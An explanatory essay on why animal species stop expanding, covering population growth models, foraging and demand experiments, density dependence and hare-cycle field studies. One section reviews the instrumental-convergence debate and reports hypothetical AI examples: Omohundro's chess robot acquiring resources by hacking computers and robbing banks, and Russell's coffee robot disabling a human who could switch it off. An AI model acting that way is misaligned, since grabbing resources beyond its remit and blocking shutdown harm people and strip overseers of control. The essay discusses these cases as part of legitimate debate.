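# Why no animal species expands without limit: bounded capability or bounded motive

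## The question and the ideas it needs

Any animal population will grow forever if its members keep leaving more offspring than are needed to replace them, yet every species stops somewhere. Biologists have mostly looked for the reason in food, enemies, disease and weather. Another possibility is that animals stop because they want no more. Ecologists and researchers who study animal motivation have long worked on parts of this question, and more recently people debating what very capable machines would do have begun to cite animals as evidence.

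In *The Origin of Species* (1859), the English naturalist Charles Darwin estimated how fast an animal population could grow. He chose the elephant, reputedly the slowest-breeding animal, and assumed that a pair begins breeding at thirty, stops at ninety and produces three pairs of young in between. He wrote that after five centuries one pair would have fifteen million living descendants.

Darwin's figure of fifteen million elephants was wrong. In June 1869 a reader signing as Ponderer wrote to the *Athenæum*, a London weekly, that Darwin's assumptions gave at most 85,524 elephants, and asked what the fifteen million was based on. Darwin then published a rule that his son George had found, in a letter headed *Origin of Species* (1869). The rule assumes that every pair produces one pair of calves at thirty, another at sixty and a last at ninety, and dies at a hundred. Pairs are therefore born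 every thirty years, to parents born on the three previous dates, so the number of new pairs is always the sum of the three numbers before it: 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44 and so on. The number of elephants alive is four times the latest number in the series, which is about 78,000 at year 480 and 18.8 million at year 750. In the last edition of the *Origin* (1872), Darwin changed his text to nearly nineteen million after 740 to 750 years. He had apparently copied the original assumptions from one worksheet and the answer from another.

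Even the corrected number is fragile. Podani, Kun and Szilágyi (2017), in *How fast does Darwin's elephant population grow?*, rebuilt the model with the age-structured method that ecologists now use, and judged nineteen million a very unlikely result under more realistic assumptions. But Darwin's point never depended on the exact total, and the general formula makes it plain why. When births exceed deaths by a constant fraction of the population, growth is exponential:

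N(t) = N₀ · e^(rt)

Here N₀ is the starting number, t is the time in years, e is about 2.718, and r is yearly births per head minus yearly deaths per head. The population doubles every 0.693/r years. In a letter to the *Athenæum* of 19 July 1869, Garbett calculated that Darwin's elephants multiply by 1.839 at each thirty-year step and so double about every 34 years, which makes r roughly 0.02, or 2% a year. If the count starts with the four elephants alive just after the first births, the formula gives about 16.5 million at year 750, a little under the exact count because it doesn't account for the founders' ages. If r were half as large, reaching the same total would take about 1,500 years. A slow breeder takes longer to reach any given number, but it will reach it as long as r stays above zero.

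How fast a population grows when unhindered does not determine the size at which it stops growing. Darwin mentions the fulmar petrel, which lays a single egg but which naturalists of his day believed to be the most numerous bird in the world. For a population to level off, its per-capita growth rate, r, has to fall to zero through fewer births or more deaths, so explaining why a species stops multiplying means explaining what brings r down.

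### What expands

A species can expand in numbers, in the area it occupies, or in the resources it uses, and these do not always increase together. A herd that doubles inside a fence eats more but occupies no new ground. A population can also spread over a wider area without adding any animals. Darwin gives an example of spread in plants: some that people had brought from America since its discovery already ranged over India from Cape Comorin to the Himalaya.

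Resource use differs from the other kinds of expansion because a single individual can increase it without leaving any descendants. Most animals can't increase it much. A mouse can eat only so much, so the total that mice consume depends mainly on how many mice there are. But a person can own one house or ten, and a machine might take over a great deal of electricity without ever copying itself. A comparison between animals and machines can therefore easily mislead if the evidence about animals concerns numbers and the prediction about machines concerns resources.

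### Who wants what

Darwin wrote that every organic being "may be said to be striving to the utmost to increase in numbers". The words "may be said" show that he meant the striving figuratively. Just before his elephant calculation, he cites one by the Swedish botanist Linnaeus, in which an annual plant that leaves only two seeds a year has a million descendants after twenty years. The arithmetic is the same as for elephants, even though a plant does not want anything.

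The question involves three levels that are easily confused in ordinary language. The lowest is the individual animal with its drives: hunger, thirst, fear, sexual arousal and other states that push it towards some things and away from others. The animal seeks things within its own life, such as a meal, a mate or a safe place to sleep. Above the individual is the population, which has a size and a growth rate but no drives. Its growth is the sum of what happens to its members, including much that none of them sought, such as being eaten.

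Natural selection happens over many generations. Individuals differ, some of the differences pass to their young, and those that lead to more surviving descendants become more common. In that sense selection favours more descendants, but it has no aim. It depends on how many descendants an individual leaves compared with others of its species, not on how numerous the species is. If bull elephants that win fights father more calves, the inherited traits that help them win will spread, even if the herd as a whole has no more calves than before.

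A species can therefore expand without any of its members wanting it to. It expands if they eat, mate and look after their young, and enough of the young survive. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style article on the theory of AI, makes a similar point about human curiosity. Selection could in principle have produced creatures that valued knowledge only as a means to spreading their genes. Humans instead have a separate drive to find things out, which they feel whether or not it helps spread their genes.

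A drive that subsides after a meal or a mating does not by itself limit a population's size. A population can grow enormously even if its members are satisfied most of the time. In Darwin's hypothetical example, each pair of elephants has only six young in sixty years, yet the population still reaches nineteen million. A population can also level off while every animal in it is still eating and breeding as much as it can. To explain a limit by such a drive, one would have to show that animals leave food uneaten, ground unoccupied or mates unsought, and that this restraint is what brings r to zero.

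### Bounded capability and bounded motive

There are two proposed explanations for why expansion stops. The first, *bounded capability*, is that animals stop because going further is impossible or would do them more harm than good. The obstacle may be an ocean, a shortage of food, a predator, or a neighbour that will fight. The animal may also lack the foresight to see that it could get more, or the tools to do so.

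*Bounded motive* is the explanation that animals stop expanding because they do not want more, even when more is easy to get. The clearest model is a satiable preference, which a finite amount of something can fully satisfy. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the website *If Anyone Builds It*, uses the preference for oxygen as its example. Someone who is breathing normally has no use for a second roomful of air and would make no effort to get it. They could easily do so, so a lack of capability does not explain why they don't.

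The definition needs the words "even when more is cheap" because how far an animal will go depends both on how much it wants something and on how hard that thing is to get. Suppose a fox will walk one mile for a rabbit but not ten. We can say that the tenth mile takes too much effort or that the fox is not hungry enough, and both descriptions are true. We can tell the two explanations apart only when rabbits become easier to get while the fox stays the same, so that we can see whether it takes more.

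This is one reason to expect mixtures. Another is that different limits can apply to different things at the same time. A lion that has just fed may ignore a passing antelope because it isn't hungry, which is bounded motive, even though over the long term the number of lions on the plain depends on the number of antelope, which is bounded capability. Bounded capability may also have produced bounded motive. If, over many generations, animals that kept gathering food beyond what they could eat or store exhausted themselves for no benefit, selection would have favoured appetites that switch off, and animals today would really not want more because their ancestors could not have used it.

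### How animals entered an argument about machines

The dispute about machines starts from *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early statement of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present unless explicitly counteracted.

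Omohundro's standard example, from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to get both, by breaking into computers and robbing banks if nothing in its goal counts against that. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) extends the reasoning to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including biological minds, insect hives and bacteria. That makes animals a fair test of the idea, although the list mixes different levels of system, and some of them, such as bacteria, multiply very well without a plan.

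The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the thesis and stated it more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. More intelligent agents are more likely to notice that these things would help. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He observes that filing a tax return helps people with nearly everything else they want to do, yet nobody would say that humans have a drive to file tax returns. The distinction matters for animals, whose hunger is a drive in the ordinary sense and may involve no plan. Critics have questioned how far the thesis holds for goals that a finite amount of something would satisfy.

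Other critics argued from evolution. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." On this view, intelligence is skill at finding means to goals that come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which is a competitive process. *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*, says that in our species reasoning "comes bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. Pinker thinks people who fear conquest by machines have mistaken a circuit in one primate's brain for the nature of intelligence. In his view, a designed system could just as well be clever and entirely self-sacrificing.

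Other intelligent animals then seem a natural source of evidence, since they show what intelligence does when combined with different traits. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, used them this way in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They write that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males live more loosely and often fight over mates. Orangutans, they add, are largely solitary. The females do not seek dominance, and the males fight only occasionally, over access to females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is tied more to testosterone than to intelligence, and that machines that never went through natural selection would have no reason to develop it. LeCun still holds much the same position. ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs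 developing superintelligence* reports that, at a conference in India in February 2026, he traced the desire to dominate to our being social animals who crave prestige.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves a Facebook exchange about the article. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that no instinct was needed. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human who might switch it off, and a button that disables the human. The robot's best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that designers would build in safeguards. He also argued that if instrumental reasons were as strong as wired-in drives, a clever animal would work out that dominating others was to its advantage and would do it even without an instinct. Orangutans are clever but do not dominate others,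 so he concluded that instrumental reasons must be much weaker than drives.

Dominance means getting one's way over other members of one's own species. It may lead to more food or more mates, but it is not the same as expansion in numbers, range or resource use. Zador and LeCun also say that survival and "propagation of the species" are goals hardwired as instincts in even the simplest organisms. Survival might be acceptable as shorthand for fear and hunger, but propagation of the species is a result of what many animals do, and no nervous system needs to contain it as a goal.

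The immediate reply is that the orangutan may stop only because it cannot go on, or because going on would take more effort than it is worth. In the discussion under *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a forum post that answers a later statement of LeCun's view, one participant remarks that even among animals dominance is often a means to an end, such as the best mates or the largest share of food. Where dominance would bring neither, an animal has little reason to seek it. Bostrom's own account allows for this. He writes that agents without easy ways to acquire or use resources may often find expansion not worth the investment, and that the same may hold for agents that face rivals of similar power. Both conditions fit an ape in a forest rather well, though he was not writing about animals there.

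Darwin had stated the biological version in 1859, writing that if you "lighten any check, mitigate the destruction ever so little", the numbers of the species will increase rapidly. He also admitted that nobody knew exactly what the checks were in even a single case. His claim is about numbers, whereas LeCun's is about wants. If its enemies vanished, a species could multiply for generations without its members wanting anything more than they do today.

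## Why stopping alone does not show which limit is at work

An animal that stops gathering food, like the fox that won't walk ten miles for a rabbit, may stop because getting more takes too much effort or because it wants no more. A small model shows why these two causes look alike and what would distinguish them.

### Two animals that stop at ten

Suppose two animals gather nuts. Each nut brings a benefit and has a cost in effort, time or danger. Each animal takes the nearest nuts first, so each further nut costs more than the one before. Economists call the benefit of one more unit the marginal benefit, and its cost the marginal cost. An animal that does as well as it can for itself keeps gathering until the marginal cost equals the marginal benefit.

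Animal A gains 1 unit of benefit from every nut, however many it already has. Gathering its xth nut takes x/10 units of effort, measured on the same scale, so the first takes 0.1 and the tenth takes 1. A stops at 10 because of bounded capability: the eleventh nut would take 1.1 units of effort and bring in only 1 of benefit. Animal B also gains 1 from each nut, but only for the first ten, and nothing after that. Gathering is much easier for B, whose xth nut takes x/100 units of effort. The eleventh would take just 0.11, but B would gain nothing from it, so bounded motive stops B at 10 as well.

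Suppose gathering now takes both animals a tenth of the effort it did before. A's xth nut takes x/100 units of effort, so A goes on to 100 nuts. B's takes x/1,000, and B still stops at 10. Before the effort changed, nothing in either animal's behaviour could have shown which one was limited by capability and which by motive.

If the effort needed for the xth nut is c times x, A stops at 1/c, and B stops at 1/c or at 10, whichever is smaller. When c is the same for both and at least 0.1, they behave identically. If a hard winter raised the effort to x/5 for both animals, each would stop at 5, and B would take five more nuts if they were easy enough to get. So the limit that stops B can change with the season, from bounded motive in a good autumn to bounded capability in a hard winter.

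Foraging theory, the branch of ecology that studies how animals search for food, uses similar reasoning. *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens, 1988) gives the standard rule that an animal feeding in a patch that gradually runs out should leave when its rate of gain there has fallen to the average rate for the whole habitat. If a bird averages two berries a minute overall, including travel time, it should leave a bush when its rate there drops to two a minute, even though berries remain and even if it is still hungry.

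Effort is only one reason an animal may stop feeding. Ecologists often write the harvest rate at which it should quit a patch as H = C + P + MOC, where C is the energy it spends, P accounts for the risk from predators and MOC is the value of what it could be doing elsewhere. Uneaten food is therefore weak evidence that an animal has had enough, since it may have left because a hawk was nearby. The rule also assumes that the forager is completely informed, which is a strong assumption for a bird.

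### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The nut model assumed that both animals gather well. Without that assumption, the same behaviour has far more possible explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows how many. The paper examines whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do, but its reasoning applies to any agent.

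They describe an agent with three objects:

- A *policy* lists what the agent does in every situation.
- A *reward function* gives each action in each situation a score, and so describes what the agent wants.
- A *planner* turns a reward function into a policy, and so contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases.

A planner and a reward function explain the agent's behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces the policy the agent follows.

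The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

Some of the explanations that always fit are very simple. An animal that gathers ten nuts may want nothing at all and follow a fixed routine that ends at ten. Or it may want only to do exactly what it does, and do it perfectly. Any explanation that fits also still fits if we reverse both what the animal wants and how well it chooses. If an animal that wants nuts and chooses well would gather ten, so would an animal that wants to avoid nuts and always picks the worst option by its own standards. This reversed explanation sounds absurd, but a fixed routine does not, at least for simple animals.

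Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices face a milder version of the problem, because they assume that people choose well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of such methods, shows that this assumption isn't enough by itself. By their count, if an agent has three possible actions in each of ten situations, its behaviour provides 20 numbers from which to infer 321 unknowns, which cover its patience, its rewards and its beliefs about what each action leads to.

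Changing the environment can help show which limit is at work. Reward functions that imply the same behaviour in one environment can imply different behaviour in another, as with the two nut gatherers when nuts became easier to gather. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. But this works only if the agent is rational. An animal like A that didn't notice the change would stay at ten nuts, and an observer would mistake it for B.

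The usual way to rule out contrived explanations is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure the contrived explanations are very simple, because they add only a line or two to whatever program generates the behaviour. Reversing a sensible explanation adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

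They also argue that the sensible explanation must be longer than the contrived ones, because it records which of the agent's choices are mistakes and how bad they are. They do not prove this, and the argument seems weaker. A complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. Physicists also manage to ignore equally contrived laws, such as one that lists everything that happens. Neither objection affects the point about minus signs.

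Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to bring in normative assumptions about what the agent is likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. For animals, the obvious assumption is that natural selection has made them fairly good at getting what they want. That is probably sound for a squirrel in its own wood and less so for one in a laboratory. The observer also has to distinguish the animal's goals from evolution's. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss treating apparent mistakes as sensible responses to an ancestral environment, but they object that this would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

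Examining an agent's internal workings may also help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action through different reasoning. Biologists can sometimes inspect an animal this way, provided they know what the parts do. For example, a hormone that rises before feeding might signal hunger or merely prepare the gut for food.

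### Two tests

If an animal responds sensibly to its circumstances, we can find out why it stops either by making it easier to go further without changing the motive, or by changing the motive without changing how hard it is to go further. The results in the nut model are as follows.

| Change | Animal A stops at | Animal B stops at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Costs cut tenfold | 100 | 10 |
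| Value of each useful nut doubled | 20 | 10 |
| Number of useful nuts doubled | (no limit to raise) | 20 |

Laboratories carry out the cost test with levers. *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption* (Newman and Ferrario, 2020) describes the usual procedure. An animal presses a lever for food or a drug in sessions of fixed length, and the experimenter changes the price, measured in presses per milligram, between sessions. When the price is close to zero, the animal stops at a preferred level, written Q₀. A small rise in price makes no difference, but past a certain price consumption starts to fall, and it eventually reaches zero. In the paper's example, a male rat's cocaine consumption is roughly flat at low prices and then drops. The rat resembles animal B where the curve is flat and animal A where it slopes down.

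The steepness of the curve is its *elasticity*, the percentage change in consumption divided by the percentage change in price. On the flat part, elasticity is close to zero. For animal A it is −1, because halving the price doubles consumption. Total work is price multiplied by consumption, so along the flat part the rat presses more to get the same amount as the price rises, and its effort peaks where the elasticity reaches −1. This shows that a motive can be both strong and bounded, since an animal may work very hard for a certain amount of something and still want no more of it when it is free. *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, a paper on mice, describes necessary goods as those whose consumption hardly changes with price.

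Some curves have no visible flat part. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023) reports elasticities of about −2.2 and −1.9 for two foods of different quality, over a thirtyfold range of prices. A 1% fall in price went with about 2% more consumption, which looks much more like animal A. The worms may still have a ceiling, since the curve could flatten at prices below the lowest one tested. So even when a cost test shows that an animal wanted more than it was getting, it can't show that the animal would never have enough.

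To test motive, an experimenter changes the animal's internal state and keeps the task the same. Shizgal's *On the neural computation of utility* describes experiments in which a diuretic drained rats of sodium. The rats' choices indicated that they then valued a salt solution much more. In a companion experiment, sugar solution built up in the rats' guts, and they came to value it so much less that some avoided it. In both experiments, the value they placed on electrical stimulation of a reward area of the brain changed little or not at all, which suggests that they had not simply become more or less energetic.

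On its own, the motive test is weaker than the cost test. In the table, doubling the value of each nut takes A to 20, and doubling the number of useful nuts takes B to 20, so an animal that gathers more when its drive is stronger might be either A or B. The result does rule out a hard barrier, because an animal behind a fence can't gather more, however much it wants to. Hormone and brain manipulations are motive tests, while food-addition experiments and biological invasions come closer to cost tests.

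### What can spoil the tests

A second limit may take over as soon as the experimenter lifts the one under study. If gathering becomes ten times easier, A should gather 100 nuts, but it will stop at 30 if the wood holds only 30. If the wood holds only ten, A won't change at all and will look exactly like B. The new limit may also lie inside the animal. Most animals take longer to digest a meal than to catch and eat it, so an animal that gets food without effort soon has a full gut. A full gut physically limits eating and also reduces hunger, so it is hard to say whether capability or motive has set the limit.

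Varying the effort needed to get food may also change the motive, because an animal that gets food easily is better fed and so less hungry. And if a rat can make only a fixed number of presses and one of its foods starts to require fewer, it can get more of all its foods, as if its income had risen. *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats' Choices between Differently Priced Commodities* (van Wingerden, Marx and Kalenscher, 2015) notes that demand theory predicts different elasticities depending on whether the experimenter adjusts the budget of presses to offset this effect.

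The motive test has the opposite weakness, because a change in hunger may alter both what an animal wants and how vigorously it works. *Curve-shift analysis of self-stimulation in food-restricted rats* (1995) shows one way to separate the two, by plotting how fast rats responded for brain stimulation against the frequency of the electrical pulses. If hunger makes the stimulation more rewarding, rats should respond just as fast at a lower frequency, and the whole curve should shift to the left. Food restriction produced this shift.

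The result also depends on what the experimenter measures. *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive and Ingestive Behavior* explains that after going without food, Syrian hamsters hoard more while burning less energy and drawing on their fat, but they don't eat more. Someone who measured only what they ate would conclude that deprivation had not increased their drive to get food. In *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation* (2011), Brandt's voles either ate more or hoarded more, depending on the test setting.

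Finally, a drive that evolved under scarcity may have no stopping point because none was ever needed. Some cichlid fish live in empty snail shells. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* reports that when researchers offered these fish printed replicas, including some with features three standard deviations beyond the average, the most common pattern was a preference that kept rising up to the most exaggerated shell. Such shells are scarce in nature, so the fish can rarely act fully on this preference, and a fish that would choose too extreme a shell has had little chance to be harmed by it.

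Foxes in a chicken coop keep killing after they are no longer hungry, and kill more than they can eat. Wildlife Online's *Does surplus killing represent a waste of energy for foxes?* explains this as a response to unpredictable food, in which a predator takes what it can while it can. A fox looks like animal A if we count the chickens it kills and like animal B if we count the ones it eats. In such cases the cost test correctly shows that circumstances were holding the animal back, but not that the animal was trying to expand, or that its descendants would behave the same way after many generations of plenty.

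### From one animal to a species

Even a clear result for a species may show nothing about what its members want. Suppose a wood yields 1,000 nuts a year and each animal in it is like B, taking ten and wanting no more. The wood supports 100 animals. If the yield doubles, each animal still takes ten, so at first 1,000 nuts are left over. Young animals that would have starved then survive, until there are 200 animals taking ten each. The species has doubled its consumption, much as a single animal of type A might increase its own, but no individual takes more than before.

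The reverse can also happen. Suppose the animals are like A, nuts are plentiful, and the wood has hollow trees for only 100 of them to nest in. If gathering a nut then takes a tenth of the effort, each animal takes 100 nuts instead of ten, but the population stays the same. A biologist who counted only the animals would miss this increase and might conclude that they had wanted no more.

Evidence about individuals is just as hard to apply to the species. Jeschke (2007), in *When carnivores are "full and lazy"*, compared how much energy carnivores need with how much they kill, and estimated that they are satiated 88% of the time on average across 16 species of birds and mammals. This assumes that an animal is satiated once its energy needs are met, which the foxes suggest is not always true. Food could still limit the numbers of these carnivores, as with the well-fed lion, because a predator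 that eats its fill on most days can lose its young in a few lean weeks.

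## How crowding, food and predators stop a growing population

In the exponential formula, the growth rate per head, r, stays the same however many animals there are. Real populations can't keep growing at a constant rate, and the simplest correction is to let births per head fall and deaths per head rise as crowding increases. Ecologists call any effect of a population's own density on its growth rate *density dependence*. It explains how a population can level off, but not what crowding does to the animals or whether capability or motive sets the limit.

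### The logistic equation

Imagine rabbits on an island. While they are few, every 100 rabbits produce 80 young a year and 30 die, so r is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Suppose that each additional 100 rabbits lower yearly births by 0.03 per head and raise yearly deaths by 0.02 per head. With N rabbits on the island:

births per head = 0.8 − 0.0003N

deaths per head = 0.3 + 0.0002N

r = 0.5 − 0.0005N

The growth rate reaches zero when N is 0.5/0.0005, or 1,000. This is the *carrying capacity*, K, the population size at which births and deaths balance in a given environment. If r₀ stands for the growth rate when animals are few, the last line becomes r = r₀(1 − N/K). Multiplying by N gives the growth of the whole population, which is the logistic equation:

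dN/dt = r₀N(1 − N/K)

The left side is the number of animals the population gains per year. On the right, r₀N is what it would gain without crowding, and the bracket is the fraction of that gain that remains with crowding. The fraction is close to 1 when animals are few, one half when N is half of K, and zero at K. Above K it is negative, so the population shrinks.

If we count the rabbits once a year, starting with 100, the yearly gain is 0.5N(1 − N/1,000):

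| Year | Rabbits | Fraction of growth remaining | Gain by next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.90 | 45 |
| 1 | 145 | 0.86 | 62 |
| 2 | 207 | 0.79 | 82 |
| 3 | 289 | 0.71 | 103 |
| 4 | 392 | 0.61 | 119 |
| 5 | 511 | 0.49 | 125 |
| 6 | 636 | 0.36 | 116 |
| 7 | 752 | 0.25 | 93 |
| 8 | 845 | 0.16 | 65 |
| 9 | 910 | 0.09 | 41 |
| 10 | 951 | | |

Without crowding, there would be about 5,770 rabbits by year 10. The population adds the most rabbits when it is near half of K, the carrying capacity, because there are already many parents and crowding does not yet limit them much.

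At 1,000 rabbits, the yearly birth and death rates are both 0.5 per rabbit, so 500 rabbits are born each year, 500 die, and the population stays the same size.

K also depends on predators, not just on the land. If foxes had been killing a tenth of the rabbits each year at every density, removing the foxes would lower the yearly death rate by 0.1 per rabbit. r₀ would rise to 0.6 and K to 1,200, with no more grass than before.

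The equation assumes that crowding acts immediately. If the effect of crowding is delayed by two years, the same rabbits overshoot, reaching about 1,370 in year 9 and falling to about 725 by year 14 before they increase again. A species whose numbers never settle may therefore still have strong density dependence.

### What crowding does

Food shortage is the most obvious limit on a growing population. When more animals share the same supply, each gets less, and a thin mother raises fewer young or none. A shortage of nest sites or burrows slows growth more abruptly. If a hillside has 100 burrows and each produces three young a year, 200 animals have 1.5 young per head and 400 have 0.75, however well they eat. Disease also spreads faster in a crowd because each infected animal meets more others.

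Predators slow a growing population only if they take a larger share of it as it grows. They may do this by gathering where prey is plentiful, switching to it from other food, or raising more young. If foxes instead eat a fixed 100 rabbits a year, they take half of a population of 200 but only a tenth of a population of 1,000, so the risk to each rabbit falls as rabbits multiply.

Weather can also hold numbers down, whatever the population's density. Suppose the island's winters become harsher and kill an extra 20% of the rabbits at every density. Then r becomes 0.3 − 0.0005N, and the population settles at 600 instead of 1,000. The cold lowers that level by 400, but crowding still makes the population settle. Without crowding, the rabbits would keep multiplying unless the weather happened to make deaths match births exactly. Even then, numbers would drift at random until they grew without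 limit or the population died out (Ziebarth, Abbott and Ives, 2010, *Weak population regulation in ecological time series*).

Ecologists argued for decades about whether density dependence regulates populations. The Australian entomologist A. J. Nicholson held from the 1930s that it must, but Andrewartha and Birch objected in 1954 that density often predicted growth poorly. They had counted thrips, tiny insects, in a rose hedge and found that temperature and rainfall accounted for almost 80% of the yearly variation in peak numbers (on a logarithmic scale). Ziebarth and colleagues argue that the thrips data support both sides. Weather could explain so much of the variation only because the population returned quickly to its usual level, which requires strong density dependence. If high or low numbers had carried over from one year to the next, the previous year's count would have been a good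 guide to the current year's.

### What long counts of animals show

In *Strength of evidence for density dependence in abundance time series*, Brook and Bradshaw (2006) looked for density dependence in yearly counts of 1,198 species: 639 invertebrates, 529 vertebrates and 30 plants. Each species had one series of counts, with an average of 22 year-to-year changes.

Brook and Bradshaw fitted five models to each series. Two had no density dependence. One of these was a random walk, in which numbers drift by chance, and the other was exponential growth. In the remaining three, r fell as numbers rose. It fell in a straight line in one, as on the rabbit island, in proportion to the logarithm of numbers in another, and along a curve of adjustable shape in the third. They then divided the support among the five models using a standard score that rewards good fit and penalises extra complexity.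 In the median species, the density-dependent models together received 74.7% of the support, or 92.2% when the random walk was left out.

Other methods gave different results. When Brook and Bradshaw picked a single best model for each species, it was density-dependent in 66.2% or 93.9% of cases, depending on the selection criterion. Traditional hypothesis tests found density dependence in only 32.6% to 49.8%. These tests detect density dependence only when the data would be very unlikely without it, so they often miss it in short series of counts. The evidence for density dependence was stronger in longer series.

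Support varied widely by species. It was 99.7% for the desert locust and 35.8% for the whooping crane, whose numbers fitted exponential growth best. A species with low support may still have a limit. Brook and Bradshaw point out that a population still rising from small numbers looks exponential, and one that has stayed near K throughout the count looks like a random walk.

Herrando-Pérez, Delean and colleagues (2012), in *Strength of density feedback in census data*, used the same collection to estimate how strong the effect is. In the median case among the 772 series that suited their model, a population 2.7 times as large had a growth rate 0.7 lower, which roughly halves the factor by which it multiplies each year. The effect was stronger in small, short-lived species. They did not claim that these populations were regulated, because density dependence is only one of the conditions for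 regulation.

*Regulation* here means that a population returns to its usual range over the long run, whereas density dependence is the immediate effect of numbers on growth. Ziebarth and colleagues found that regulation often looked weak. In more than 35% of the series with at least 20 years of data, a population pushed away from its usual level would take over six years to get halfway back. Longer series tended to show weaker regulation.

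Later studies, which Johnson (2024) describes in *Weak signals, strong debates*, have not settled the matter. Knape and de Valpine found in 2012 that counting errors could make density dependence look strong when it is not. If one year's count is too high by accident, the next will probably be lower, as if crowding had reduced the population. Thibaut and Connolly then found more evidence for density dependence by analysing many populations together in one layered model. In 2024 Gebreyohannes and Houlahan examined 16,000 population series and found that including density dependence did not significantly improve predictions.

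The choice of model explains much of the disagreement, as Johnson's own study shows. He fitted 26 models to each of 1,020 population series at least 25 years long. Depending on the model, between 12% and 50% of populations appeared weakly regulated, and between 1% and 45% strongly regulated. He found no good reason in the data to prefer one model. For example, when he fitted the models to a 63-year record of American black bears, their forecasts were similar for the next year and then diverged.

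Density dependence was much easier to estimate. The models gave roughly the same result: a typical disturbance shrinks by half in two or three years, which Johnson calls moderate. So the dispute is mostly about how strongly populations return to a usual level over decades. Hardly anyone involved doubts that growth eventually slows as numbers rise.

None of these studies can identify what slows a population's growth. Ziebarth and colleagues warn against inferring causes from the strength of regulation and give the example of *Euphranta connexa*, a fly whose young eat seeds. In half of the 22 years of one study, the flies attacked more than 90% of their host plant's seed pods, so they were competing hard for food. Yet their numbers varied about a hundredfold because the seed crop did. To find out which limit is at work, researchers have to remove a suspected one and see whether the population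 grows.

### Feeding the hares and fencing out the lynx

Snowshoe hares in the northern forests of Canada and Alaska multiply and crash about every ten years. Their numbers can fall from 300 per square kilometre to one, according to Ker's *Arctic stakeout yields hare-raising results*, a University of British Columbia news report. The zoologist Charles Krebs and his colleagues began studying the cycle near Kluane Lake in the Yukon in 1976.

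*Using experimentation to understand the 10-year snowshoe hare cycle* (Krebs, Boonstra and Boutin, 2018) describes tests of whether hares crashed because they ran out of winter food. Researchers put out commercial rabbit chow, which raised hare density while numbers were growing and at the peak but did not stop the decline. After critics objected that chow was unnaturally rich, the team felled large spruce and aspen trees and left them on a nine-hectare plot for the winter so that hares could eat the twigs and bark. Hares there declined in step with hares that received no extra food.

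During the next cycle, the team spent eight years changing the food supply and predators' access to hares on areas of one square kilometre. They spread chow all year on two areas and built an electric fence around another to keep out lynx, coyotes and other mammals that hunt hares. Another area had both a fence and chow. They fertilised two others to help the wild plants grow, and left several untouched for comparison. Hares could pass through the fences, and hawks and owls could fly over them.

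*Impact of Food and Predation on the Snowshoe Hare Cycle* (Krebs, Boutin and colleagues, 1995) reports that, over the peak and decline of the cycle, the predator fence doubled hare density, extra food tripled it, and the two together raised it 11-fold. Density would have risen fourfold if the effects were additive and sixfold if they were multiplicative. Each treatment evidently did more when the other was present, which is expected if hares can make full use of extra food only when feeding is safe. Fertiliser improved plant growth but did not increase the number of hares.

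The treated populations still declined. Food alone did not change the decline, but Ker reports that the fence and food together delayed it. Survival in the fenced area with food was high enough to keep hares at the density of a normal peak well after the other populations had crashed. The decline still came partly because of birds of prey, which did about 40% of the killing and which the team tried and failed to keep out with nets and fishing line.

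Researchers knew how the hares died because many wore radio collars. From 1989 to 1993 predators killed 83% of the collared hares that died, and 9% starved. *Proximate causes of losses in a snowshoe hare population* (Boutin, Krebs and colleagues, 1986) reports that in the previous cycle, starvation rose ninefold and predation 1.6-fold in the winter of peak density, and that predators caused 58% of that winter's losses. The 2018 review's statement that predators killed virtually all the adult hares seems a little too strong for the peak years.

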